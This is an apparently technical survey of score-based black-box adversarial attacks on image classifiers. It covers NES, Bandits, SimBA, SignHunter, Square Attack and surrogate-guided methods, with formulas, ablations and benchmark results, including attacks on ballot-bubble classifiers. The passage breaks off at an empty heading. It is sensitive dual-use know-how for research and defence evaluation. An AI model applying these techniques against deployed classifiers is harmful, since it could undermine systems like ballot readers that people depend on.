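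The same calculation explains why whole-image directions suit the l∞ norm. Under l2, 100 random pixels and 100 random whole-image directions have the same expected squared cosine. Under l∞, an attacker who knows the slopes of only 100 pixels can reliably achieve about 0.04% of the possible fall in loss by moving those pixels. An attacker who probes 100 whole-image directions can guess the sign of every pixel's slope slightly better than chance, and moving all the pixels accordingly achieves roughly $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the possible fall, about 1.9%. Achieving a fifth of the possible fall takes about 107,000 queries with single pixels and about 21,000 with whole-image directions, using two-sided differences in both cases.

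### Bandits and its two priors

Ilyas and colleagues argue that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They show that it nearly matches least squares, which picks the shortest vector consistent with all the measured slopes. Their numerical guarantee is weak because, for 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized input, they bound the gap between the two methods' inner products with the gradient by $1.25\,\|g\|^2$, and that gap can never exceed $\|g\|^2$ anyway. A better reason to believe that the two methods nearly match is that random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other.

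If the claim holds, an attacker can do better only by knowing something about the gradient before querying. Ilyas and colleagues found two regularities in the gradient that provide such knowledge, and they call them priors.

The time prior is the assumption that successive gradients are similar. In an NES attack, the cosine similarity between gradients at neighbouring steps averaged about 0.9 over 1,000 images, and the gradients remained correlated even with l2 steps of length 4. An attacker who starts each estimate from scratch wastes this information.

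The tile prior assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values. Averaging a gradient over square tiles left its direction much the same, even when the tiles were fairly large. The attack used tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, which gives a grid of about 50 × 50 tiles on a 299 × 299 image.

Bandits takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the loss of the action chosen in each round. The attack keeps a running estimate $v$ of the gradient and carries it from step to step. In each round, it draws one random direction $u$ and makes two queries, on either side of the current estimate. Written for a loss that the attacker minimises, the l2 version is

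$$\Delta = \frac{L\big(x + \rho(v + \delta u)\big) - L\big(x + \rho(v - \delta u)\big)}{\rho\,\delta}\,u$$

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\Delta, \qquad x \leftarrow \Pi\!\left(x - \gamma\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}\right)$$

where ρ and δ set the width of the probes, η and γ are step sizes, and Π is the projection. To use the tile prior, the attacker stores $v$ and $u$ on the coarse grid and enlarges them before each query.

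When the loss is nearly linear, Δ is about $2\langle g, u\rangle u$, so $v$ is a running sum of single-direction estimates. After 50 rounds, it combines 50 directions and has used 100 queries. NES also uses 100 queries to make one estimate from 50 pairs, but Bandits moves the image 50 times in that many queries. The saving depends on the gradients being similar at all 50 positions. If they aren't, old measurements skew the estimate.

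The original experiments used Inception-v3, 10,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Failures, l∞ | Failures, l2 | Mean queries where NES succeeded, l∞ | Same, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 34.4% | 1,735 | 2,938 |
| Bandits, time prior only | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1,214 | 2,421 |
| Bandits, both priors | 4.6% | 15.5% | 703 | 999 |

Moving from NES to the time-only version halves the failures under l∞ but makes little difference under l2. Adding tiles cuts the remaining l∞ failures by more than half and the l2 failures by about half. The paper's mean query counts cover only each attack's own successes. Under l∞, the time-only version has a slightly higher mean than NES, at 1,781 against 1,735, because it succeeds on more of the hard images.

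The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the priors, because NES and time-only Bandits also use different numbers of queries per step (NES uses 100 under l∞ and 10 under l2). Ilyas and colleagues didn't test a version with tiles alone, so the results can't show how much tiles would have helped NES. Their statement that Bandits consistently beats NES is also too strong. On VGG-16 under l2, Bandits failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%, possibly because they kept the settings they had tuned for Inception-v3.

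### How wide should the probes be?

A narrow probe measures the slope at the current input more accurately, as long as the scores are exact. If they aren't, dividing by a small width magnifies their error. For example, when the attacker sees the loss rounded to four decimals, rounding can change a two-sided slope estimate by up to 0.5 with ZOO's width of 0.0001. A width of 0.01 reduces that limit to 0.005, but curvature then causes more error.

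Whole-image probes work better when scores are imprecise. With σ = 0.001, each pixel value changes by about 0.001, but on a 299×299 image these changes add up to an l2 length of about 0.52. The typical difference between the two queried losses is about 5,000 times larger than when the attacker changes one average pixel by 0.0001. ZOO's coarse grid narrows this gap because each grid value changes many pixels at once.

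The input format also limits how small a change can be. Ordinary 8-bit images have brightness steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If an interface accepts only such images, rounding removes a change of 0.0001. Noise with σ = 0.001 survives in only about 5% of the original image's pixel values, where it exceeds half a brightness step.

The published widths are hard to compare because they multiply directions of different lengths. A typical NES direction on a 299×299 image is about 518 long, while Bandits directions are about 1 long. Ilyas and colleagues used grid search to choose finite-difference widths of 0.1 for l∞ and 0.01 for l2, so a width that works in one setting isn't a safe default for another.

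### Flat and masked losses

If the loss is the same at every probe, every difference is zero and so is the gradient estimate. The attacker has then used the queries without learning which direction to move in. This can happen when a classifier is so confident that its probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0.

The white-box attack that Chen and colleagues imitated keeps pixel values valid by writing each one as $x = (1 + \tanh w)/2$ and searching over $w$. The slope of $x$ with respect to $w$ is $2x(1 - x)$, which vanishes as $x$ approaches 0 or 1. Most pixels in handwritten-digit images are near these limits, so the estimated gradients vanished on those images. For them, Chen and colleagues searched over the pixel values directly and clipped them after each update. They kept the substitution for CIFAR-10, where few pixels are near the limits and it made the attack converge faster.

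A wider probe may help where gradient masking has flattened the loss around the input. If the loss is constant within 0.01 of the input along some direction and falls beyond that, a probe of 0.02 detects the decrease, while a probe of 0.001 detects no change. But the attacker doesn't know the size of the flat region in advance, and a probe that is too wide misses useful local detail.

Opposite pairs can also miss an improvement, because the basic estimator uses only the difference between the two probes' losses. If the loss falls equally on both sides of the input, the estimated slope is zero, even though either probe would be a better input than the current one. An attacker could compare each probe's loss with the current loss without extra queries, provided the current loss is already known and the probe lies inside the ball.

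### Where these methods stand now

The success rates and query counts above date from 2017 and 2018 and are now outdated. In the 2025 version of BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues rank SignHunter, which recovers only the signs of the gradient, first among gradient-estimation attacks. PRGF, which uses a surrogate model to guide its gradient estimate, comes close to MCG, the overall leader. So gradient estimation remains competitive, though the versions that rely on queries alone have fallen behind.

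Zheng and colleagues also compare NES with PGD, which uses the exact gradient, by plotting both attacks' paths on a ResNet-50 in two dimensions. They think the paths partly explain why NES needs more queries and sometimes fails where PGD succeeds. The plots cover only three images per attack, and reducing a path from so many dimensions to two can distort its shape. The cosine calculation is stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

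Two defence papers from 2026 treat ZOO, NES and Bandits mainly as background. *Random Logit Scaling* cites SignHunter and Square Attack as examples of attacks that can succeed with only dozens of queries. Javeri and colleagues describe gradient estimation as the early approach and search-based attacks as the later, often more efficient one. Both papers still analyse the basic estimator because a defence must withstand it too.

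The bound that Javeri and colleagues prove for gradient estimation is too loose to predict query counts. Without the defence, it allows the number of steps to grow with the cube of the dimension $d$, so going from 268,203 pixel values to 7,500 tile values would reduce the bound by a factor of about 46,000. In the Bandits experiments, adding tiles reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of only 1.7 under l∞ and 2.4 under l2, on the images that NES could solve.

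## How does random search produce candidates, and why do square patches work well?

Random search uses one query per candidate because it draws each change at random instead of estimating the gradient first. But most random changes to an image with 150,000 values barely affect the loss, so the attack's effectiveness depends on the distribution it draws from.

### SimBA: one direction, two signs

SimBA starts from a fixed set of directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. At each step it randomly picks a direction it hasn't used, adds a small multiple of it to the image and queries the classifier. If the original class's probability falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same multiple instead, and if that fails too, it leaves the image as it was.

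In the simplest set, each direction changes a single pixel value. Guo and colleagues also tried low-frequency cosine waves, which change the whole image smoothly. On ImageNet, 98% of the wave directions lowered the probability with one sign or the other, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. If the first sign tried is right half the time, an accepted step takes about 1.5 queries with waves and 2.2 with pixels. The median untargeted attack on a ResNet-50 needed 582 queries with waves and 944 with pixels.

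But some images have no adversarial example among the low frequencies. In targeted attacks, the wave version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10's much smaller images, the wave version averaged 353 queries and the pixel version 322, so the waves gave no advantage.

Because the directions are perpendicular, $T$ accepted steps of size $s$ move the image by an l2 distance of exactly $s\sqrt{T}$ if no pixels are clipped. With Guo and colleagues' step of 0.2, an l2 ball of radius 5 allows 625 accepted steps. After that, SimBA can't take another step within the ball, because it can't undo earlier ones.

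SimBA is even less suited to the l∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every pixel value. Trying each value of a 299 × 299 image once would take about 400,000 queries, so an l∞ attack needs to change many values per query.

### Searching the corners of the ball

An l∞ ball is a box, and a linear loss reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, so the best l∞ step uses only the signs of the gradient. Real losses are not linear, but Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful l∞ attacks usually still change every value by +ε or −ε. An attacker can therefore search only the corners, choosing a sign for each value.

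That still leaves $2^d$ corners. The Parsimonious attack (2019) and SignHunter (2020) reduce the number of choices by giving whole blocks of the image the same sign. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, both attacks start with a coarse grid, search for better signs block by block, then refine the grid and continue from the signs found so far.

Here is the idea on an image with four values and a linear loss with gradient (3, −1, −2, −2), where ε is 1 and each round halves the blocks:

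| Query | What the attack flips | Signs tried | Change in loss from the original | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing (start) | + + + + | −2 | yes |
| 2 | all four | − − − − | +2 | no |
| 3 | first half | − − + + | −6 | yes |
| 4 | second half | − − − − | +2 | no |
| 5 | first value | + − + + | 0 | no |
| 6 | second value | − + + + | −8 | yes |
| 7 | third value | − + − + | −4 | no |
| 8 | fourth value | − + + − | −4 | no |

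The search finds the best corner at query 6. One-sided differences would have given the full gradient in five queries, so block flipping doesn't learn every sign in fewer queries. Its advantage is that every query tests a real candidate, and the coarse flips come first. By query 3, the attack has achieved three quarters of the possible fall.

An attack on an ImageNet image rarely gets near the last round. SignHunter averages 129 queries on a ResNet-50, which with this halving scheme would be just enough to test 64 blocks of about 2,350 values each. Coarse blocks can only work this well if neighbouring values often need the same sign, and the tile prior in Bandits is based on the same assumption.

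Zheng and colleagues class SignHunter as gradient estimation, which matches its inventors' description of it as a way to estimate the gradient's signs. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SignHunter, they set the probe width to the ball's radius ε, so each probe was a corner of the ball. Comparing two estimated slopes then amounts to comparing the losses of two candidates.

### Square Attack in the l∞ ball

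Square Attack also searches the corners, but without a fixed grid. From its striped starting image, each iteration does the following:

1. Look up the current side length $h$ in a schedule.
2. Place an $h \times h$ square at a random position in the image.
3. For each colour channel, draw +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value in the square.
4. Clip the result to the ball and to valid pixel values, query it, and keep it if the loss is lower.

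The factor of two keeps the image at a corner. Adding −2ε to a value that is ε above its original moves it to ε below, while adding +2ε leaves it where it was after clipping. Each draw therefore overwrites the square with one of eight colour shifts, so later squares can correct earlier ones. Only values within ε of 0 or 1 fall short of the full ε shift, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

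The squares shrink as the attack proceeds, much as step sizes do in gradient descent. The first square covers 5% of the image, and the attack halves that share eight times over 10,000 iterations. On a 224 × 224 image, this gives the following sides:

| Iterations, up to | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side in pixels | 50 | 35 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

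The schedule scales with the query budget. On an undefended ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the median attack ends after 11 queries, so the small squares used later matter only for the hardest images. The starting share, the attack's one free parameter, also has little effect on this model. When Andriushchenko and colleagues varied it from 1.25% to 40%, the attack never failed and its average stayed below 140 queries.

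### What the ablation shows

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared stripes with a uniformly random start, and also changed parts of the generator, in a set of tests on the same ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images. Every version succeeded on every image, so only the query counts differ.

| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
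| Scattered | one per value | uniformly random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | uniformly random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
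| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Over ten runs with different random seeds, the full attack's average was 72 with a standard deviation of 2, so the attack's randomness can't explain the gap between 73 and 83. The gap between 91 and 93 is too small to interpret.

Gathering the changed pixels into a square reduces the average number of queries the most, and using one sign per channel helps more when the pixels form a square. Sharing a sign this way lowers the average from 153 to 73 for squares, but only from 401 to 339 for scattered pixels.

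With scattered pixels, the stripes cut the median query count from 132 to 48 but leave the average about the same. They apparently speed up attacks on easy images but not on hard ones.

Some of the difference between 93 for rectangles and 73 for squares may come from size rather than shape. Andriushchenko and colleagues made the rectangles by multiplying each side of the square by an independent random factor, which kept the area the same on average. But the areas vary widely, and about half of the rectangles cover less than 40% of the square's area.

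### Two explanations for the squares

Andriushchenko and colleagues' first explanation concerns convolutional filters. A filter in the network's first layer looks at a small window of $s \times s$ pixels, and a change can affect its output most when it fills the whole window. An $a \times b$ rectangle contains

$$(a - s + 1)(b - s + 1)$$

such windows, and for a given area a square contains the most. With filters of 7 × 7 pixels, a 14 × 14 square contains 64 full windows, while a 7 × 28 rectangle of the same area contains 22. Scattered pixels hardly ever fill one. For large patches the exact shape matters less, since a 50 × 50 square contains 1,936 windows and a 25 × 100 rectangle still has 1,786.

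This argument only gives an upper limit on the change in a filter's output. The output changes by that much if the signs of the perturbation match those of the filter's weights, but a square with one sign per channel often can't match them. An edge-detecting filter, whose weights sum to zero, doesn't respond to a uniform shift inside the square. The argument therefore supports using compact patches, but gives no reason to use one sign per channel.

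The second explanation supplies that reason. Random search accepts a change only when the loss falls. If the changes average to zero and the loss has bounded curvature $M$, the expected fall in one iteration is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|\langle g, \delta\rangle| - \tfrac{M}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient and δ is the proposed change. The second term depends only on how many values change and by how much, so the attacker wants changes that line up with the gradient in one direction or the other. Suppose the gradient has the same value $v$ throughout an $h \times h$ square in one channel. With a single sign, every pixel contributes in the same direction and $|\langle g, \delta\rangle|$ equals $2\varepsilon h^2 |v|$. With independent signs, most contributions cancel and the average is only about $1.6\,\varepsilon h |v|$. For a 25-pixel square, the single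 sign is about 31 times better.

The measured gain from sharing signs is a factor of 2.1, so real gradients are far from constant over such squares. The gradients also differ between colour channels, which would explain why using one sign for all three does worse than using a separate sign for each.

Each explanation covers only part of the ablation. The filter argument can account for the drop from 401 to 153. This drop can't come from better alignment with the gradient, because when signs are independent, the expected inner product is no larger for a square than for the same number of scattered pixels. The further drop from 153 to 73 fits the gradient argument instead.

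Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels, and needed between 48 and 86 queries on average. They take this as a sign that the attack also works on other network designs. But this is a weak test of the filter argument, because a dilated filter still covers a square window, which compact patches fill best.

### The convergence result and its gap

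Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search converges under certain conditions. The loss must be smooth, the proposed changes must average to zero, and for step sizes $\gamma_t$ and some positive constants $C$ and $\tilde C$ they must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_t\|_2^2 \le \gamma_t^2\, C \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,|\langle \delta_t, v\rangle| \ge \tilde C\,\gamma_t\,\|v\|_2 \;\text{ for every direction } v.$$

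The second condition means that no direction may be invisible to the search. With $\gamma_t = \gamma/\sqrt{T}$, the smallest expected gradient met in $T$ iterations then satisfies

$$\min_{t \le T}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\gamma\,\tilde C\sqrt{T}}\left(L(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\,L(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 C M}{2}\right)$$

For a bounded loss, four times as many iterations halve the bound.

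Square Attack fails the second condition. Suppose the direction $v$ is a checkerboard of +1 and −1. Every 2 × 2 square contains two of each, so a one-sign square has an inner product of zero with $v$. If the gradient had this pattern, no 2 × 2 proposal would change the loss to first order, and the attack could stall even though the gradient isn't zero. Similar patterns exist for every square size larger than one pixel. (The paper's appendix gives the checkerboard formula as $(-1)^{kl}$ for row $k$ and column $l$, but it should be $(-1)^{k+l}$.)

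The condition holds for squares with an independent sign for each value, so the proof covers the variant that averaged 153 queries. The faster attack used in practice has no such guarantee. It effectively skips directions that real gradients rarely have, so that it can search the common ones faster.

Even for the slower variant, the theorem applies to a different problem from the attack's, because it assumes that the attacker can move anywhere, without a ball or valid pixel range. Inside a ball, a vanishing gradient isn't the right goal. A linear loss, for example, has the same nonzero gradient everywhere, including at the best corner. The theorem supports random search in general, but the evidence for Square Attack is experimental.

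### The l2 version

Under the l2 norm, the attacker can't choose each value of the perturbation separately, because the squared values can sum to at most ε². Once the sum reaches that limit, increasing one value in magnitude requires decreasing another.

Square Attack picks two random windows of the same size. It erases the perturbation in the second window and uses the freed length in the first, along with any length that earlier clipping left unused. For example, suppose there is one channel, the windows don't overlap and no length is unused. If the perturbation has length 2 in the first window and 1 in the second, its new length in the first is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$. The total length stays exactly ε until the attack clips the image to valid values.

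In the first window, the attack mixes the existing perturbation with a new pattern that has two peaks of opposite sign and fades towards the edges. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because l2 perturbations tend to concentrate on a few places with high contrast. On the ResNet-50 with a radius of 5, the attack averaged 616 queries with this pattern and 650 with a single-peak version. Giving every value in the pattern its own random sign raised the average to 1,050 and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%, so shared signs matter here too. The starting pattern matters less than under l∞, and the four they tried averaged between 616 and 696 queries.

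An attack that searches only corners can fail badly under l2. SignHunter's l2 version changes every value by the same magnitude, $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$. On the handwritten-digit classifier, at an l2 radius of 2, SignHunter left 95.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 16.7% for Square Attack.

### The original l∞ comparison

Square Attack became known through a comparison on three ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images, 10,000 queries and ε = 0.05. These results date from 2019 and 2020, but later papers still rely on them.

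| Attack | Average queries, Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Failures on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 | 3.4% |
| Parsimonious | 722 | not reported | not reported | 1.5% |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 | 1.0% |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 | 0.3% |

SignHunter needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many queries as Square Attack. On the ResNet-50, the provable variant of Square Attack averaged 153 queries, slightly more than SignHunter, though its median was lower (15 against 39). On Inception-v3, an attack that evolves the colours of fixed tiles had a lower median than Square Attack (20 against 24), but it failed on 2.3% of images.

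Andriushchenko and colleagues took the Parsimonious results from the Parsimonious paper but ran Bandits themselves. They found a bug in the Bandits code, which chose the images to attack without applying the normalisation the network expected. Fixing it cut Bandits' l∞ failure rate on VGG-16 from the published 8.4% to 2.0%, and its l2 failure rate from 17.2% to 10.2%. The bug may explain some of Bandits' poor result on VGG-16 in its original paper, where NES failed less often than Bandits under l2.

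Square Attack's lead varies with the task. On Inception-v3, the Parsimonious attack needed 3.7 times as many queries as Square Attack in untargeted attacks but only 1.6 times as many in targeted ones (7,184 against 4,584), and both succeeded on every image in the targeted test. The low query counts were also measured at a large radius. At ε = 4/255, about a third of that radius, Square Attack's average on the ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652 queries.

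### Do the squares still work on transformers?

All three of those networks are convolutional, and one of the two explanations depends on convolutional filters. Vision transformers instead split the image into patches and combine information across them through attention, so squares might not have the same advantage against them.

The 2025 version of BlackboxBench found that, for most methods, the transformer ViT-B/16 was harder to attack than a ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T was also harder to attack, even though it is fully convolutional, so the absence of convolutions can't fully explain ViT-B/16's resistance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the newer networks have smoother, less fragmented boundaries between classes, but they base this on two-dimensional pictures, which show very little of a space with 150,000 dimensions.

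Their summary ranking, which uses the ResNet-50 as the target, puts Square Attack first among random-search attacks. A harder target could slow every attack without changing their order, or it could remove the leading attack's advantage, and the ranking doesn't show which would happen.

Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack on newer networks, using 1,000 correctly classified images per network, ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. Without any defence, accuracy under attack was 1.6% for WideResNet-50, 3.1% for RegNet-Y and 15.1% for MaxViT-T. The attack still succeeded on about 85% of images against MaxViT-T, but nine times as many images withstood it as on WideResNet-50. MaxViT-T combines attention with convolutions, so it isn't a clean test of whether square patches depend on convolutions to work well. Fu and colleagues also found Bandits and SignHunter too weak to be useful, but they give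 no figures for comparing them with Square Attack.

Squares may keep some advantage on a pure transformer, because ViT-B/16 first applies the same linear filters to each 16 × 16 patch, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16 pixels. A 50-pixel square always covers at least four whole patches, while a 13-pixel square covers none. By the filter argument, large squares should still work well and small ones should lose part of their benefit. Repeating the ResNet-50 ablation on a ViT would test this.

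### Unusual images

In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked eight classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The inputs are 40 × 50 pixel greyscale images. For each classifier, they used 500 correctly classified images, half blank and half filled, with an l∞ radius of 16/255.

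| Classifier | Type | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | convolutional | 0.4% |
| Spiking ResNet20 | convolutional, spiking neurons | 2.0% |
| ProtoPNet-ResNet20 | convolutional, prototype-based | 33.4% |
| Spiking VGG16 | convolutional, spiking neurons | 45.6% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 49.6% |
| ProtoPNet-VGG16 | convolutional, prototype-based | 50.0% |
| CaiT | transformer | 50.0% |
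| SVM | linear | 50.0% |

The transformer is far more robust than the ResNet20 but no more robust than a linear classifier or a VGG16, so the type of architecture again does not explain the differences.

The repeated 50% suggests that the attack made the classifier mislabel every image of one class and none of the other. If so, one class has no robustness at this radius and the other has complete robustness, which the average hides. Two label-only l∞ attacks also left the linear classifier at exactly 50%, so the limit more likely comes from the classifier than from the square patches.

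Of the eleven attacks, Square Attack reduced accuracy the most on five of the eight classifiers. But it had 60,000 queries per image while the other query-based attacks had 10,000, so this ranking doesn't show that squares are the better generator for ballots. The ballot images also restrict the generator. In a greyscale image, a square has one sign instead of one for each of three colour channels, and where the paper is pure white, the attack can only darken it or leave it unchanged.

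### Sparse attacks

Squares are a poor choice when the limit is on the number of changed pixels (the l0 norm), because even a 3 × 3 square uses nine. The attacker's main problem is then choosing which pixels to change. SimBA's single-pixel directions are a simple way to generate sparse candidates, although SimBA doesn't limit how many it uses. BruSLeAttack (2024) is a score-based attack designed for l0 limits.

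Acharya and colleagues tested another attack, SA-MOO, which evolves a population of candidates to keep the changed pixels few and the changes small. With one pixel allowed, it left CaiT, the linear classifier and the spiking ResNet20 at 100% accuracy, but reduced VGG16 and both ProtoPNet models to 50%. These figures can't be compared with Square Attack's, because SA-MOO could change one pixel by any amount, while Square Attack could change every pixel slightly.

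### Generators from 2026

Two recent papers treat random-search attacks as established tools. One of them, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), proposes a new generator and gives SimBA and Square Attack as examples of random search.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* uses other attacks to guide its diffusion model and allows each one up to a fixed number of queries per call, so a single diffusion step can use many queries. Within this method, SimBA and Square Attack propose their usual kinds of change, but they keep a change when it raises the log-probability of the strongest wrong class, which the attack picks again at every query. Other researchers have kept Square Attack's loop and trained a model to choose the squares.

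## How much do surrogate models and learned generators help?

Square Attack's patches rest on a guess about gradients that holds for many image classifiers. An attacker who fully controls a similar classifier, a surrogate model, can make a far more specific guess. The surrogate gives an exact gradient for the very image under attack, at no cost in queries. This knowledge can enter the candidate generator in several ways:

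| What the attacker brings | What the queries then settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A finished adversarial example | How to repair it if it fails | A transfer attack followed by random search |
| One preferred direction | How far to trust that direction | P-RGF |
| A small set of directions | How to combine them | Subspace Attack |
| A set of surrogates | How much weight each one gets | BASES |
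| A trained source of perturbations | How to adapt it to the target | CG-Attack, MCG |

### Starting from the surrogate's answer

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to run a white-box attack on it and submit the result to the target as the first candidate. If that candidate fools the target, the attack ends there. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of BlackboxBench shows how much transfer depends on the target. I-FGSM takes repeated small steps along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, and PI-FGSM adds a form of momentum.

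| Target | Success of I-FGSM | Success of PI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 69.2% |
| Inception-V3 | 36.7% | 57.2% |
| PyramidNet-272 | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| WRN-28-10, adversarially trained | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The near-certain success on VGG-19 is to be expected if that network was itself the surrogate. On the ResNet-50, an attack that starts from a transferred adversarial example would succeed on half to two thirds of the images with very few queries. On the adversarially trained network, it would succeed on hardly any, and the better transfer method doesn't help there either.

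### P-RGF: mixing the surrogate's gradient with random directions

P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free) estimates the target's gradient from probes, as NES does, but tilts every probe towards the surrogate's gradient. Let $v$ be that gradient scaled to length 1, and let $w_i$ be a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to $v$. The attacker probes along

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w_i$$

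The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each probe follows the surrogate.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine between $v$ and the target's true gradient. With $q$ probes in $d$ dimensions, minimising the expected squared error of the suitably rescaled estimate gives λ = 0 if $\alpha^2 \le 1/(d+2q-2)$ and λ = 1 if $\alpha^2 \ge (2q-1)/(d+2q-2)$. Between the two limits,

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2 dq-\alpha^4 d(d+2q-2)-1}$$

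The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it. A probe along $v$ gives the slope in that direction. The squared slope along a random direction averages $\|g\|^2/d$, so a few random probes give the approximate length of the gradient $g$. Dividing the slope along $v$ by this length gives an estimate of α.

For a CIFAR-10 image ($d$ = 3,072) and 50 probes, the formula leads to these approximate cosines with the true gradient:

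| Surrogate's cosine α | Best λ | 50 random probes | P-RGF's mixture | One probe along $v$, 49 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.127 | 0.137 | 0.161 |
| 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.127 | 0.156 | 0.195 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.200 | 0.235 |

A useless surrogate does no harm here, apart from the queries needed to estimate α. But the mixture improves only slightly on the better of its two components. Measuring the surrogate's direction separately works better, because a mixed probe returns a single number from which the two contributions can't be separated. In the last row, however, P-RGF needs only one probe, because all its probes coincide when λ = 1.

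The surrogate matters much more on larger images. With 50 probes on a 224 × 224 colour image, random directions reach a cosine of only about 0.018, and the best λ is 1 once α passes 0.026, so even a barely related surrogate beats the random probes. If the attacker searches a coarse grid of 7,500 values instead, this threshold for α rises to about 0.114. But an attacker who always follows $v$ is running a transfer attack, and must keep measuring α to notice when the surrogate stops being useful.

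### Several surrogates

Subspace Attack uses surrogate gradients to choose a small subspace and searches it for perturbations. Suppose five surrogates have gradients perpendicular to one another, each with a cosine of 0.1 to the target's gradient. Five probes then give a gradient estimate with a cosine of $\sqrt{5 \times 0.01}$, or 0.22, to the target's gradient. Random probing would need about 150 directions to match this on CIFAR-10 and about 7,500 on a 224-pixel image. The gradients of real surrogates overlap, so five would give a lower cosine. More probes inside the subspace cannot recover the part of the target's gradient that lies outside it.

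BASES moves the search away from pixels altogether. It gives each of $N$ surrogates a weight $a_i$ and solves a white-box problem on the weighted ensemble:

$$\delta(a) = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i L_i(x_0+\delta)$$

The attacker queries the target with $x_0 + \delta(a)$, changes a weight in response to the scores, and solves the problem again. With 20 surrogates, the attacker searches over 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values, and every query tests a complete adversarial example. However, the attack can succeed only if some weighting of the ensemble produces a perturbation that fools the target.

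### Learning a distribution of perturbations

CG-Attack trains a conditional normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into perturbations suited to a given image. Training it on finished adversarial examples would require a great many of them. Zheng and colleagues describe the way round this: sample perturbations from the ball, compute their loss $L$ on the surrogate, and fit the flow to a distribution of the form

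$$\log P(\delta \mid x) = -\beta L(x+\delta) + \text{constant}$$

so that perturbations with a lower loss become more probable. Against the target, the attacker keeps part of the trained flow and adjusts the rest with an evolution strategy, which samples perturbations, queries them and shifts towards the better ones. Keeping only part of the flow leaves room to correct what was peculiar to the surrogate.

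MCG (Meta Conditional Generator) fine-tunes a generator for each image and fine-tunes a surrogate on past queries to imitate the target model. It passes the generated examples to an existing attack, so part of its performance comes from that attack.

A trained generator isn't enough by itself to keep the number of queries low. AdvFlow also samples from a pre-trained flow, but it doesn't use a surrogate to identify which perturbations mislead a classifier. Zheng and colleagues found that, on a ResNet-50, it eventually reached a high success rate but needed many queries per image.

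### What BlackboxBench found

The 2025 version of BlackboxBench contains 988 evaluations of 16 score-based attacks. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues used an l∞ radius of 0.03 and an l2 radius of 3. MCG leads overall in both untargeted and targeted attacks. MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack reach high success rates with the fewest queries.

Subspace Attack also uses a surrogate, but Zheng and colleagues place it in the group below, with Square Attack and SignHunter. So having a surrogate doesn't guarantee that an attack will rank above those without one, and how it uses the surrogate matters.

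They also write that the leading four beat the other methods at every radius, but their own figures contradict this. At an l∞ radius of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack tie for the highest success rate, at 31%. At 32/255, every method except NES reaches 100%. Any advantage in success rate must therefore lie between these extremes. They also wrongly date the rise of surrogate-assisted attacks to 2022, when Subspace Attack and P-RGF had both first appeared in 2019.

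Square Attack leads only the random-search category, but it is still a sensible way to model an attacker who has no surrogate. Testing a defence only against Square Attack, as Fu and colleagues did, doesn't show whether the defence works against an attacker who gets useful directions from a surrogate network, which the defence can't affect.

### When surrogate and target differ

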